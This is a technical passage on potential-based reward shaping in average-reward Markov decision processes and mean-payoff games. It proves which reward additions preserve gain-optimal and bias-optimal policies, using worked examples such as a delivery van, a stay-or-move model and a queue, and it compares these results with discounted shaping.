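Gurvich, Karzanov and Khachiyan (1988) applied potentials to mean-payoff games thirty years after Gallai, in *Cyclic games and an algorithm to find minimax cycle means*. In these games two players move a token along the weighted edges of a graph, one trying to maximise the long-run average weight and the other to minimise it. Their algorithm solves such games by repeatedly changing the potentials, and they showed that some potential makes the best immediate moves optimal in the long run. Ohlmann (2021), in *The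 GKK Algorithm is the Fastest over Simple Mean-Payoff Games*, remarks that others later rediscovered these transformations "numerous times".

In their 2011 paper, Boros and colleagues also list earlier uses, by Hoffman and Karp in 1966 for stochastic games and by Karp in 1978 for cycles of minimum average weight. In their 2015 paper, however, they write that Hoffman and Karp used potentials only implicitly, as variables of linear programs. In the 2011 paper, they trace the discounted form to the 1988 article, which appeared eleven years before Ng, Harada and Russell proved that discounted shaping preserves optimal policies in discounted MDPs.

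Boros and colleagues extended the method from deterministic games to games with random transitions. A potential that makes immediately optimal moves optimal in the long run always exists when only one player chooses at each position, but may not exist when both players choose at once. Their 2011 paper presents a three-state game, due to Vrieze, that has optimal strategies but no such potential. If the first state's potential is set to zero, the average of the other two would have to be at most −1 for one player and at least 1 for the other.

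For an MDP, the potentials are the dual variables of a standard linear program, so they are easy to compute. Whether they are also easy to compute for two-player games is an open question. In *A symmetric recursive algorithm for mean-payoff games*, Ohlmann (2026) proposes a new algorithm based on potentials and notes that no known deterministic algorithm solves these games in subexponential time.

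### The canonical form

A suitable potential can turn a long-run problem into a choice between immediate rewards. Suppose the highest gain g in an MDP is the same from every state, and let h solve the average optimality equation, g + h(s) = max_a [r(s,a) + E h(s')]. If Φ = h, the shaped reward for taking a in s is r(s,a) + E h(s') − h(s). Its maximum over actions is g in every state, and an action's slack is the amount by which its shaped reward falls short of g.

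A myopic policy always takes an action with the highest immediate reward. After this shaping, it earns g in expectation at every step, and no policy can earn more at any step. Since shaping preserves gains, the myopic policy is also gain-optimal for the original reward. Boros and colleagues call the transformed problem the canonical form of the original.

For example, a delivery van has three states: depot, road and town. At the depot, the driver can do local work for a reward of 2 and stay there, or set out on the road, which gives a reward of 0. On the road, the driver can try to reach town, which gives a reward of 0 and succeeds half the time; otherwise the van stays on the road. The driver can also sell the load at the roadside for a reward of 5 and return to the depot. In town, the only action is to sell the load for a reward of 12 and return to the depot.

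A myopic driver with these rewards does local work at the depot, for a gain of 2, and would sell at the roadside if already on the road. Setting out and selling at the roadside earns 5 every two steps, a gain of 2.5. Setting out and trying for the town until the van arrives earns 12 per round trip. Each round trip takes four steps on average, including two attempts to reach the town, so the gain is 3.

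With g = 3 and h(depot) = 0, the best of these policies satisfies 3 + h(town) = 12 + h(depot) in town, so h(town) = 9. On the road, 3 + h(road) = h(road)/2 + 9/2, so h(road) = 3. At the depot, setting out gives 0 + h(road) = 3, which equals g + h(depot). The other actions give less than g + h: local work gives 2 rather than 3, and the roadside sale gives 5 rather than 6. These values of h therefore solve the optimality equation.

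| State and action | Original reward | Expected addition | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot: local work | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Depot: set out | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Road: try for the town | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Road: sell at the roadside | 5 | −3 | 2 |
| Town: sell | 12 | −9 | 3 |

With the shaped rewards, a myopic driver sets out and keeps trying for the town. The other policies' gains are also unchanged. For example, the driver who always sells at the roadside now alternates between earning 3 and 2, which still averages 2.5.

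The canonical potential can be as large as the losses it has to offset. In the version of stay-or-move where the reward is 2 for staying at y and −1,000,000 for moving from x, h(y) − h(x) is 1,000,002. Shaping raises the reward for moving to 2, while the reward for staying at x is 1, so a myopic agent moves.

### Approximate potentials

Computing h exactly amounts to solving the decision problem, but an approximate potential still gives bounds on the highest gain. For any potential Φ, let m(s) be the highest expected shaped reward available in state s. At every step, any policy's expected shaped reward is at most the largest m(s), and the myopic policy's is at least the smallest m(s). The highest gain from any starting state therefore lies between these two values, and the myopic policy's gain is at most their difference below it.

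For the van, Φ = 0 gives best immediate rewards of 2, 5 and 12, so the highest gain lies between 2 and 12. A rough guess of Φ(depot) = 0, Φ(road) = 4 and Φ(town) = 8 gives 4, 2 and 4, which narrows the range to between 2 and 4. The myopic policy for this guess is to set out and try to reach the town. This policy is gain-optimal, although the bounds alone do not prove it.

The 2015 algorithm of Boros and colleagues narrows the range systematically. In the sign convention used here, it takes every state whose best immediate reward lies in the upper half of the range and raises its potential by a quarter of the range. In the van model, starting from Φ = 0, only the town's best reward is in the upper half. Raising the town's potential by 2.5 lowers its best reward from 12 to 9.5 and leaves those of the other two states at 5 and 2. If the highest gain differs between starting states, no potential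 can reduce the range to zero.

An exact potential h can also be used to prove that no policy has a gain higher than g. Anyone who knows the transition probabilities can add h(s') − h(s) to the rewards and check that no action's expected reward exceeds g. Finding h may take much more work than checking it.

The certificate need not be unique. In stay-or-move, the average optimality equation has many solutions, even when solutions that differ only by a constant are counted as one. Akian, Gaubert and Hochart (2016), in *Generic uniqueness of the bias vector of finite zero-sum stochastic games with perfect information*, show that such non-uniqueness is exceptional. If the reward for staying at y in stay-or-move is lowered from 1 to 0.9, h(x) − h(y) must equal 1, and the solution is unique up to an additive constant.

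When the highest gain depends on the starting state, a myopic choice can be suboptimal even if the best immediate reward in each state equals the highest gain from that state. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at x whether it stays or moves to y, and after moving it stays at y forever with a reward of 0 per step. The highest gain and the best immediate reward are then both 1 at x and both 0 at y. Moving to y maximizes the immediate reward at x but reduces the gain from 1 to 0.

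The canonical form for such models therefore also requires every immediately optimal action to preserve the highest gain in expectation. Boros and colleagues ensure this by adding Cg to the potential, where g is the optimal gain function and C is a large constant. This adds C[E g(s') − g(s)] to each action's reward, which is zero if the action preserves the expected gain and negative if it reduces it. In the example, C = 1 lowers the reward for leaving x from 1 to 0, so the myopic choice is to stay.

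### The converse for communicating models

In a communicating MDP, constants and potential differences are the only additions that shift all gains equally. Let F(s,a) be any addition to the expected rewards. It changes the gain of π by P*_π F_π, where F_π is the vector of expected additions under π. This change is the gain of F itself and does not depend on the original reward. If it equals the same number c for every policy and every starting state, then some potential Φ satisfies

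F(s,a) = c + Σ P(s'|s,a)Φ(s') − Φ(s)

for every state s and action a.

For the proof, treat F − c as a reward function. Every policy then has gain zero, so the highest gain is zero, and the average optimality equation has a solution h with

h(s) = max over a of [F(s,a) − c + E h(s')].

Hence the slack D(s,a) = h(s) − F(s,a) + c − E h(s') is nonnegative for every state-action pair. This inequality is also the one-player case of a lemma in *A Convex Programming-based Algorithm for Mean Payoff Stochastic Games with Perfect Information* by Boros, Elbassioni and colleagues (2016). By that lemma, some potential makes the best immediate reward at most t in every state if and only if the value of the game is at most t from every starting state.

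Now let π give every action positive probability. Because the model is communicating, π can get from any state to any other, so all states form one recurrent class and every state-action pair has a positive long-run frequency. A policy's average slack equals the highest gain minus its own gain, which here is 0 − 0. An average of nonnegative numbers with positive weights is zero only if all the numbers are zero. So D(s,a) = 0 for every pair, which gives

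F(s,a) = c + h(s) − E h(s').

Setting Φ = −h completes the proof.

The potential is unique up to a constant. If two potentials produce the same F, their difference Δ satisfies E Δ(s') = Δ(s) for every action. At a state where Δ is largest, every possible next state must have the same value of Δ. Since every state can be reached from there, Δ is constant.

The proof uses only the highest gain of F and the gain of one policy that takes every action with positive probability. If these are equal, all gains of F are equal. Checking deterministic policies is also enough, because they attain both the highest and lowest gain of F.

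For the van, the theorem reduces to three equations:

- F(local work) = c
- F(set out) + F(roadside sale) = 2c
- F(set out) + 2F(try for the town) + F(town sale) = 4c

These equations determine the five additions from three free numbers, c, Φ(road) and Φ(town) (Φ(depot) is set to zero). For example, the van's owner could charge the driver a deposit of 1 on setting out and refund it after a sale at the roadside or in town, which corresponds to c = 0 and a potential of −1 on the road and in town. This changes no policy's gain. If the owner refunded the deposit only in town, the gain of selling at the roadside would fall from 2.5 to 2.

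In a communicating MDP with N states and K state-action pairs, the additions that shift every policy's gain by the same amount form an N-dimensional subspace of the K-dimensional space of all additions. The constant contributes one dimension and the potential contributes the other N − 1. If F may depend only on the current state, the set can be much smaller. For example, if the agent can stay in any state, F(s) must equal c for every s, so only the constant remains.

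### Cycles and end components

When all transitions are deterministic, the converse can be stated in terms of cycles. If every state can reach every other, the addition F has the same mean c on every cycle if and only if, for some potential, F on each transition equals c plus the potential at its end minus the potential at its start.

Gallai's lemma gives a direct proof. Subtracting c from F on each edge makes the total around every cycle zero. No cycle total is then positive, so the lemma gives a function s with s(end) − s(start) ≥ F − c on every edge. Each edge lies on some cycle, and both sides of the inequality sum to zero around that cycle, so the inequality cannot be strict on any of its edges. Therefore F = c + s(end) − s(start) on every edge.

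In stay-or-move, the cycles are staying at x, staying at y, and moving from x to y and back. The additions for staying must both equal c, and the two additions for moving must sum to 2c. If c = 0, a designer who adds 10 to the reward for moving from x to y must subtract 10 from the reward for moving back.

For a general finite MDP, potential differences are necessary only within end components. An addition F shifts every policy's gain by the same c from every start if and only if some function Φ satisfies

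F(s,a) = c + E Φ(s') − Φ(s) for every pair (s,a) in an end component.

For all other pairs F can take any value, because no policy can take them again and again.

The proof uses the fact that two end components that share a state can be merged into one. Each state therefore belongs to at most one maximal end component, which is one not contained in any larger end component. The state-action pairs in a maximal end component form a communicating MDP. Any policy for this smaller MDP extends to a policy for the whole MDP, so the converse gives a potential for the component. Different maximal end components share no states, so their potentials combine into a single function Φ, which can take any values at states outside these components.

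Conversely, suppose that F has this form. Any recurrent class of a policy, together with the actions the policy takes there, is an end component. The potential differences average to zero over that class, so the average of F there is c. Rewards in transient states don't affect the long-run average. F therefore changes the policy's gain by exactly c from every starting state.

If the owner can also sell the van for good and then earn 0 forever, the sale belongs to no end component, so F can assign it any value. The step that repeats after the sale does belong to an end component. Adding 1 to the reward for that step alone would raise the gain from selling the van from 0 to 1 and leave the gains of the other policies unchanged.

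The constant c must be the same in every maximal end component. This holds automatically in a unichain model, which has only one maximal end component. If it had two, some policy could stay in whichever one it started in. That policy would have two recurrent classes, which a unichain model doesn't allow.

### Preserving the order or only the best policies

The theorems above concern additions that shift all gains equally. Positive scaling is the only other change that preserves the order of all policies, including randomised ones. If rewards r and r' give the same order in a communicating MDP, then r' equals λr plus a constant and a potential difference, for some λ > 0.

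We can prove this by representing each policy that uses every action as a vector of long-run frequencies, the fractions of steps it spends on each state-action pair. Any weighted average of two such vectors is also the frequency vector of a policy that uses every action, and gain is a linear function of these frequencies. If two linear functions order the vectors identically, they have the same ties, so unless both are constant, one must be a positive multiple of the other plus a constant. If both are constant, λ = 1 works.

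It follows that r' − λr has the same gain c under every policy that uses every action. The long-run frequencies of any other policy are limits of the frequencies of such policies, so its gain under r' − λr is also c. The converse theorem then gives the potential.

Raising the roadside price from 5 to 5.5 keeps the van's deterministic policies in the same order, with gains of 2, 2.75 and 3, but changes the order once randomised policies are included. At the original price, selling at the roadside tied with a policy that does local work on 80% of its steps at the depot, sets out on the rest and always tries for the town. That policy averages four steps of local work per four-step trip, so it earns 20 every eight steps, a gain of 2.5. At the new price, selling at the roadside has the higher gain of the two.

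A designer who wants to preserve only the gain-optimal policies for one known reward has much more freedom. In the canonical form, actions with zero slack must still have a reward of g, but every other action can have any reward below g. The gain-optimal policies are still exactly those that take only zero-slack actions in their recurrent states. In the van's original rewards, the designer can set local work to any value below 3 and, independently, the roadside sale to any value below 6. The designer can also combine these changes with scaling, a constant and any potential difference.

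This freedom disappears when the designer does not know the reward. Suppose that adding F preserves the gain-optimal policies of a communicating MDP for every possible reward, including −F. Adding F to −F gives zero reward, under which every policy is gain-optimal, so every policy must also be gain-optimal for −F. All policies therefore have the same gain under F, and by the converse theorem F is a constant plus a potential difference.

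*Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) draws the same distinction for discounted reward, stating that any other shaping that preserves the optimal policy must rely on assumptions about the rewards and transitions. In *Calculus on MDPs*, Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022) define an addition to the reward as optimality-preserving only if it works for every reward and every MDP whose transitions are in an allowed set. They compare potential differences to conservative force fields in physics, where the energy needed to move between two points does not depend on the route. The argument with −F needs only one communicating MDP with known transitions, because the reward can vary freely.

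The van example illustrates the risk of relying on a known reward. Cutting the roadside price from 5 to −1,000 does no harm while the town price is 12, because the best policy never sells at the roadside. If the town price drops to 6, the trip to town has a gain of only 1.5. At the original roadside price, the best policy would then be to sell at the roadside, for a gain of 2.5. After the cut, the agent does local work instead, for a gain of 2. The refundable deposit leaves the best policy unchanged at either town price.

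## What potential differences do to bias-optimal policies

The van owner's deposit does not affect the average because the driver gets it back on every trip. An agent that moves to a high-potential state and stays there never gives back the potential difference. This one-time bonus leaves the gain unchanged but adds its full amount to the bias, so undiscounted shaping can change which gain-optimal policy is bias-optimal.

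### The bias after shaping

Over T steps from s_0, the rewards that shaping adds sum to Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). Since the gain stays the same, the bias changes by the long-run average of Φ(s_T) − Φ(s_0). The starting potential is fixed, and the expected value of Φ(s_T), averaged over T, tends to P*_πΦ. If h'_π denotes the bias after shaping, then

h'_π = h_π − Φ + P*_πΦ.

The formula h_π = (I − P_π + P*_π)⁻¹(r_π − g_π) gives the same result. Multiplying out, and using P_π P*_π = P*_π P*_π = P*_π, one finds

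(I − P_π + P*_π)(P*_π − I) = P_π − I.

Multiplying the shaping term (P_π − I)Φ by the inverse matrix therefore gives (P*_π − I)Φ, the change in the bias. *Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning for Multichain MDPs* (Yu and Heidt, 2026) uses this identity to bound the losses of learned policies.

The term −Φ is the same for every policy, so it has no effect on the ranking at a given start. The term P*_πΦ is the gain that π would have if Φ were the reward, and it generally differs between policies. For two gain-optimal policies π and σ,

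h'_π − h'_σ = (h_π − h_σ) + (P*_πΦ − P*_σΦ).

Shaping therefore ranks gain-optimal policies by the sum of their original bias and their long-run average potential. If a policy spends a tenth of its time in a state, giving that state a potential of 10 adds 1 to this sum, which offsets a one-time reward loss of 1.

Under discounted shaping, the last potential is multiplied by γ^T, which tends to zero as T grows, so its term vanishes. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (2020) restates the result that the optimal value of each action in s then shifts by −Φ(s) alone. Because this shift is the same for every action in s, their order doesn't change.

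### A reversal in stay-or-move

In stay-or-move, let Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(y) = 10. The reward is now 10 for moving from x to y, −10 for moving back, and still 1 for staying. The three deterministic gain-optimal policies change as follows.

| Policy | Average potential from x, y | Original bias at x, y | Shaped bias at x, y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay everywhere | 0, 10 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Move from x, stay at y | 10, 10 | −1, 0 | 9, 0 |
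| Stay at x, move from y | 0, 0 | 0, −1 | 0, −11 |

Before shaping, staying everywhere was the only bias-optimal policy. After shaping, an agent at x does better by moving to y and staying there. It collects a total reward of 10 + (T − 1) = T + 9 over T steps, compared with T for an agent that stays at x. Both still average 1 per step in the long run.

A small potential is enough for the reversal. Moving from x loses one unit of original reward, so it becomes bias-optimal when Φ(y) exceeds Φ(x) by more than 1. If Φ(x) exceeds Φ(y) by more than 1, moving from y becomes bias-optimal instead. If the difference is less than 1 in either direction, staying everywhere remains the only bias-optimal policy.

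An example that Yu and Heidt use for another purpose can illustrate such a reversal. In state x, a process can remain forever with reward 0 or exit to z, where the reward is also 0 forever. The exit has a reward of 1 in one version and −1 in the other. Both choices always have gain zero, but exiting gives a higher total reward in the first version and remaining does in the second. Yu and Heidt point out that a method that uses only gains cannot distinguish the two versions. A potential difference with Φ(x) = 0 and Φ(z) = 2 turns the second version into the first by adding 2 to the exit reward.

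### A reversal with one recurrent class

In these examples the policies settle in different recurrent classes, but a reversal does not require this. For example, suppose an agent starts at s and chooses between two loops. One goes to u and back, with reward 0 on the way out and 2 on the way back. The other goes to w and back, with reward 1 on each step. The model is unichain because every policy keeps returning to s.

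Both loops have gain 1. On the loop through u, the running total of reward minus gain alternates between −1 and 0, so the bias at s is its average, −0.5. On the loop through w, the total is always 0, so the bias is 0. The loop through w is bias-optimal because its reward comes earlier.

Now let Φ(u) = 10, with Φ zero elsewhere. The loop through u gives a reward of 10 on the way out and −8 on the way back. Its gain is still 1, but the running total of reward minus gain goes 9, 0, 9, 0, so its bias at s is the average, 4.5. The formula gives the same result, since the agent spends half its time at u, which makes the average potential 5 and the bias −0.5 + 5 = 4.5. The loop through w never visits u, so its bias is still 0, and the loop through u is now bias-optimal.

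The agent loses the bonus of 10 again on every round trip, but holding it half the time still raises the bias. After an even number of steps, the two loops have the same total reward. After an odd number, the loop through u is 9 ahead with shaping and 1 behind without it.

The effect also occurs in a chain without oscillation, so it does not depend on averaging over an oscillating total. Suppose that at each step in s the agent remains there with probability 1/2, whichever loop it has chosen. Choosing u gives an expected reward of 1/2 in s and a reward of 2 in u, while choosing w gives a reward of 1 in both states. With either choice the agent spends two thirds of its time in s, and the gain is 1. The biases at s are −1/3 for choosing u and 0 for choosing w. With Φ(u) = 10, the average potential when choosing u is 10/3, so the bias at s for that choice becomes 3. The expected total for choosing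 u then settles 3 units above the expected total for choosing w.

### Payment on entry or on completion

Potential differences also arise when the timing of a payment changes. *Bias optimality in controlled queueing systems* (1998), by Haviv and Puterman, concerns a gatekeeper who admits customers to a queue or turns them away. The gatekeeper earns a reward R for each customer on admission and pays a holding cost that depends on how many customers are in the system. A control limit is a rule that admits customers until their number reaches a given level. Haviv and Puterman showed that at most two control limits can be gain-optimal and that, when there are two, only the larger is bias-optimal. They conjectured that the smaller would be bias-optimal if the gatekeeper received the reward when a job was completed. *A note on bias optimality in controlled queueing systems* confirms the conjecture.

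The bias formula explains the direction of this reversal. Let Φ be −R times the number of customers in the system. Each admission then subtracts R from the reward, which cancels the payment on entry, and each completion adds R. Moving the payment to the end of the job is therefore undiscounted shaping. For a system that starts empty, this change lowers a policy's bias by R times the average number of customers. The policy with the larger limit keeps more customers in the system, so its bias falls more.

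In a small discrete-time version, each step brings either a customer arrival or a service completion, with equal probability, and a completion has no effect if the system is empty. The system holds at most three customers, R is 12, and each customer in the system costs 2 per step. Control limits of 1 and 2 both have gain 2, while a limit of 0 has gain 0 and a limit of 3 has gain 1.5.

| Control limit | Average number of customers | Bias from empty, paid on entry | Bias from empty, paid on completion |
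|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 4 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 9.33 | −2.67 |

With payment on entry, the larger limit's bias is ahead by 5.33. Changing the payment date lowers its bias by 12 × 0.5 = 6 more than it lowers the smaller limit's, which leaves it 0.67 behind. The gatekeeper is paid the same amount for the same customers in both cases, but at different times. Lewis and Puterman open their survey chapter with several questions about bias, including how it relates to the timing of rewards. For this kind of change in timing, the term P*_πΦ describes that relation.

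### The two-stage computation

The standard way to compute bias-optimal policies leads to the same formula. *Computing a Bias-Optimal Policy in a Discrete-Time Markov Decision Problem* reduces the task to simpler decision problems. In outline, one first solves the average optimality equation for h and keeps only the actions that attain its maximum. One then maximises the long-run average of −h over the policies that use only these actions.

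To see why the second stage works, suppose the highest gain is g from every state and let h be a solution of the average optimality equation. Call an action greedy if its slack is zero. A policy π that takes only greedy actions satisfies g + h = r_π + P_π h. Its own bias satisfies g + h_π = r_π + P_π h_π. Subtracting the two equations gives

h − h_π = P_π(h − h_π).

A vector that P_π leaves unchanged is also unchanged by the long-run matrix, so h − h_π = P*_π(h − h_π). Since P*_π h_π = 0, the right-hand side is P*_π h, and

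h_π = h + P*_π(−h).

All greedy policies share the first term. The second term is the gain of π for the reward −h, so maximising it over these policies gives the highest bias among them.

Cao and Zhang (2005), in *Bias Optimality for Multichain Markov Decision Processes*, obtain this equivalence for models in which every policy keeps all states in one recurrent class. In these models, every gain-optimal policy is greedy, and the biases of any two such policies differ by the same constant in all states. Lewis and Puterman (2001), in *A probabilistic analysis of bias optimality in unichain Markov decision processes*, turn the unichain problem into one of minimising an average cost, which they use to explain why bias implicitly discounts future rewards. In the two-loop example, setting h(s) = 0 in the optimality equation gives h(u) = 1 and h(w) = 0. The value at u is higher because the agent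 there has yet to receive the larger reward. Taking −h as the reward penalises time spent waiting for it. The loop through u spends half its time at u, for an average of −0.5, and the loop through w has an average of 0.

After shaping, h − Φ solves the average optimality equation:

r(s,a) + E Φ(s') − Φ(s) + E[h(s') − Φ(s')] = r(s,a) + E h(s') − Φ(s).

Both sides of the equation fall by Φ(s), so each action's slack is unchanged and the same actions are greedy. Only the second stage changes, since its reward is now −h + Φ instead of −h. In the loop example, this reward is 9 at u and 0 elsewhere, and its averages are 4.5 and 0, which are the shaped biases found above.

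In a unichain model, h is unique up to a constant and every bias-optimal policy is greedy for it, so the two stages always find the bias-optimal policies. Because Φ can be any function of the state, so can −h + Φ, which means that shaping can completely replace the objective of the second stage. The canonical potential Φ = h removes that objective by making −h + Φ zero everywhere. In the loops example, this potential has Φ(u) = 1 and gives every step of both loops a reward of exactly 1, so it is no longer possible to tell from the rewards which loop originally had the earlier reward.

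### Several recurrent classes

When policies can settle in different recurrent classes, the average optimality equation may have solutions that differ by more than a constant, and the first stage has to find the right one. In stay-or-move with Φ(y) = 10, every h with h(x) − h(y) between 9 and 11 solves the shaped equation. If the difference is 10, moving from x has slack 1, so the first stage discards it even though it is part of the bias-optimal policy. Moving from x has zero slack only when the difference is 9.

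Yu and Heidt present a pair of nested equations that selects the right solution. When the highest gain is the same from every state, the pair consists of the average optimality equation and

k(s) = max over the greedy actions a of [−h(s) + Σ P(s'|s,a) k(s')],

where k is a second unknown function. Cao and Zhang have the same condition as the last of their three, after one for the gain and one for the bias. The equation for k is solvable only if h is the optimal bias.

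In shaped stay-or-move, suppose h(x) − h(y) lies strictly between 9 and 11. Staying is then the only greedy action in both states, so the second equation becomes k(s) = −h(s) + k(s). This requires h(x) = h(y) = 0, which contradicts the assumed difference. If the difference is 11, staying is still the only greedy action at x, so h(x) = 0 and h(y) = −11. At y, the equation then requires k(y) ≥ 11 + k(y), which is impossible. A difference of 9 allows a solution, with h(y) = 0 and h(x) = 9, the highest biases in the table above.

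The original optimal bias was 0 in both states, so subtracting Φ from it gives 0 at x and −10 at y. The result still solves the shaped optimality equation, but it is no longer the optimal bias. With several recurrent classes, shaping can therefore change both the outcome of the first stage and the reward in the second.

Yu and Heidt turn the two stages into a learning algorithm for models where the highest gain may depend on the starting state. The first phase subtracts an estimate of the optimal gain from each reward and learns discounted values with a discount factor close to one. These values approximate the optimal bias, and the algorithm keeps only the actions that are nearly greedy for them. Using those actions, the second phase maximises the long-run average of the negated learned values. If the tolerances are small enough and the discount factor is close enough to one, the algorithm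 eventually produces bias-optimal policies. With shaped rewards, these policies are bias-optimal for the shaped problem, which may not be the problem the designer cares about.

### When bias-optimal policies survive

If P*_πΦ is the same for all gain-optimal policies, shaping changes all their biases by the same amount from each starting state, so the bias-optimal policies stay the same. In the loop example this holds whenever Φ(u) = Φ(w), because the agent spends half its time at s and half at u or w whatever it chooses. A bonus for leaving s that is subtracted when the agent returns therefore doesn't change which policies are bias-optimal, provided it is equal on both loops.

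In many tasks, every policy reaches the same final state, and *An Average-Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Computing Bias-Optimal Policies* uses such tasks to motivate bias optimality. The average potential in these tasks is the potential of the final state under every policy, so shaping with any potential leaves the bias-optimal policies unchanged.

If there are two final states, the designer has to give both the same potential. Suppose an agent can walk to exit A for a reward of 2 or to exit B for a reward of 5, and earns 0 forever afterwards. With a potential of 10 at A and 0 elsewhere, the totals become 12 and 5, so the agent takes the wrong exit. A policy that never finishes can cause the same problem. If the agent can wander forever without penalty, wandering also has gain zero, and a high potential in the states where it wanders can make it bias-optimal. A small penalty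 per step prevents this by making the gain of wandering negative.

Every potential also preserves the bias-optimal policies if the model is unichain and only one policy is greedy for the average optimality equation. A gain-optimal policy has zero slack in all its recurrent states, so it agrees there with the greedy policy. Its recurrent class is therefore also recurrent under the greedy policy, which has only one such class because the model is unichain. All gain-optimal policies then spend the same long-run fraction of time in each state, so P*_πΦ is the same for all of them.

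The unichain assumption is necessary. In the original stay-or-move example with h = 0, staying everywhere is the only greedy policy, but a potential of 10 at y changes the choice at x from staying to moving. Staying everywhere produces two recurrent classes, and a gain-optimal policy that moves once ends in only one of them.

The delivery van satisfies the second condition. Every policy returns to the depot, and each state has only one action with zero slack, so no potential changes the bias-optimal policy at these prices. If the roadside price rises from 5 to 6, however, selling at the roadside also has a gain of 3 and becomes greedy. Its bias from the depot is −1.5, compared with −3.75 for continuing to try for the town, so selling at the roadside is bias-optimal. A potential of 4 on the road and 12 in town changes these biases to 0.5 and 1.25, which makes trying for the town bias-optimal.

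When neither condition holds, a potential still has a limited effect if its range is small enough. The average potentials of two policies differ by at most the range of Φ, which is its largest value minus its smallest. Suppose every deterministic gain-optimal policy that is not bias-optimal has a bias at least δ below the highest in some state. If the range of Φ is less than δ, none of these policies can become bias-optimal, but the potential may still break ties among policies that were all bias-optimal before. In stay-or-move, δ is 1, which is the limit found above.

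Shaping can change how higher-order criteria rank policies even when the policies have equal average potentials. Cao and Zhang (2005) develop these criteria without discounting in *The nth-Order Bias Optimality for Multi-chain Markov Decision Processes*. The second-order bias of a policy π is its bias for the reward −h_π. Shaping adds to this the bias π would have if Φ were the reward, which can differ between policies with the same average potential.

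### Only constants are safe in every environment

A designer who knows neither the transitions nor the original reward cannot check these conditions, and so needs additions to the reward that are safe in every environment. For bias optimality, a short derivation proves that only constants are safe.

Suppose the states and actions are fixed, with at least two states and at least two actions in each state. An addition F(s,a,s') to the reward for each transition is safe if, for all transition probabilities and all original rewards, every policy that is bias-optimal after the addition was bias-optimal before. This is a weak condition because it allows the addition to break ties between bias-optimal policies.

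A constant c is safe. It raises every gain by c, so reward minus gain does not change, and neither does any bias.

Conversely, suppose F is safe, and let the original reward be −F, as in the argument for gains. Adding F makes the reward zero, so every policy is bias-optimal after the addition. Since F is safe, every policy must also be bias-optimal for −F. All policies therefore have the same gain and bias under −F, and so also under F. This holds for every choice of transitions.

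Now take any two states s and s' and any two actions a and b at s. Let b lead from s to s', and let every other action in every state leave the agent where it is. Consider two policies that start at s:

- An agent that repeats a stays at s. Its gain under F is F(s,a,s), and its bias there is 0.
- An agent that takes b moves to s' and then repeats some action d. Its gain is F(s',d,s'), and its bias at s is F(s,b,s') − F(s',d,s').

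Equal gains require F(s,a,s) = F(s',d,s'). Equal biases require F(s,b,s') = F(s',d,s'). The states and actions were arbitrary, so F has the same value for every transition.

A potential difference always passes the test on gains, because it is zero when the agent stays in the same state. The test on biases then requires Φ(s') − Φ(s) = 0 for every pair of states, so the potential must be constant.

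The proof uses an original reward that exactly cancels the addition, but ordinary rewards also produce outright reversals. Suppose F equals c for staying anywhere and c + d for the move from s to s', with d positive. If the original reward is −d/2 for the move and 0 for staying, staying at s is the only bias-optimal choice before the addition. After it, the bias at s is d/2 for moving and 0 for staying, so moving is the only bias-optimal choice. If d is negative, the same rewards produce the opposite reversal.

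Knowing the transitions gives the designer some freedom back, even if the reward remains unknown. In a communicating MDP, the safe additions to the expected rewards are exactly those of the form

F(s,a) = c + E Φ(s') − Φ(s), with P*_πΦ the same for every policy π.

Such additions are safe by the first condition above. For the converse, all policies have the same gain under F by the argument with −F, so c and Φ exist by the converse theorem for gains. The bias of π under F is −Φ + P*_πΦ. This bias must also be the same for every policy, and Φ does not depend on the policy, so P*_πΦ must be the same for every policy.

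In the model with two loops, this permits any constant plus a potential with Φ(u) = Φ(w). In stay-or-move, an agent at x can stay there, for an average potential of Φ(x), or move once and stay at y, for an average of Φ(y). These averages must be equal, so only constants are safe there, even for a designer who knows every transition.

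## Comparison with discounted and Blackwell-optimal policies

Only constant potentials preserve the bias-optimal policies in every environment. For discounted reward, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* that shaping with any potential leaves the optimal policies unchanged, for any transitions and any original reward. The shaping term must use the same discount factor as the optimality criterion.

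### The theorem for discounted shaping

As in the undiscounted case, the shaping rewards telescope. Over N steps their discounted sum is

[γΦ(s_1) − Φ(s_0)] + γ[γΦ(s_2) − Φ(s_1)] + … = γ^N Φ(s_N) − Φ(s_0).

In a finite MDP, the term γ^N Φ(s_N) goes to zero as N grows, so shaping lowers every policy's value from s_0 by Φ(s_0). This changes neither the order of the policies nor how far each falls short of the best. Klassen (2016) notes in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping therefore preserves near-optimal policies as well as optimal ones.

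The lecture notes *Reward Shaping* (2025) credit Porteus with a similar theorem in 1975, twenty-four years before Ng and his co-authors published theirs.

In the stay-or-move example, an agent that moves to y and stays there gradually loses its shaping bonus under discounting. Let Φ(x) = 0, Φ(y) = 10 and γ = 0.9. Moving from x to y adds 0.9 × 10 = 9 to the reward, and each later step at y subtracts (1 − 0.9) × 10 = 1. Discounted to the time of the move, these subtractions total 0.9/(1 − 0.9) = 9, which cancels the bonus. Undiscounted shaping subtracts nothing while the agent stays at y, so the agent keeps the whole bonus.

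Adding a constant to every reward is a special case of discounted shaping. If Φ equals k in every state, shaping adds −(1−γ)k to the reward at every step, and a suitable k produces any constant.

Shaping can change the optimal policy when a task ends in a state with nonzero potential. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) defines a terminal state as one that the agent never leaves and that gives zero reward, and requires the potential there to be zero. Consider again the agent that can take exit A for a reward of 2 or exit B for a reward of 5. With γ = 0.9 and a potential of 10 at A and zero elsewhere, the agent receives 2 + 9 = 11 for entering A. If the reward stays at zero after the exit, no later negative shaping rewards cancel the 9, so the agent wrongly chooses A over B.

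### What the converse covers

Ng and his co-authors also proved a converse. Their abstract states that any other transformation "may yield suboptimal policies unless further assumptions are made" about the MDP. According to the course notes *Inverse RL*, for any addition that is not potential-based, there are transitions and an original reward for which shaping fails. For a particular choice of transitions and reward, a larger class of additions may be harmless.

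The argument with −F from the earlier sections gives a short proof. For fixed transitions, adding F to −F makes all policies tie, so a safe F must give them all the same discounted value V(s). In that case V(s) = F(s,a) + γE V(s') for every action, and setting Φ = −V gives

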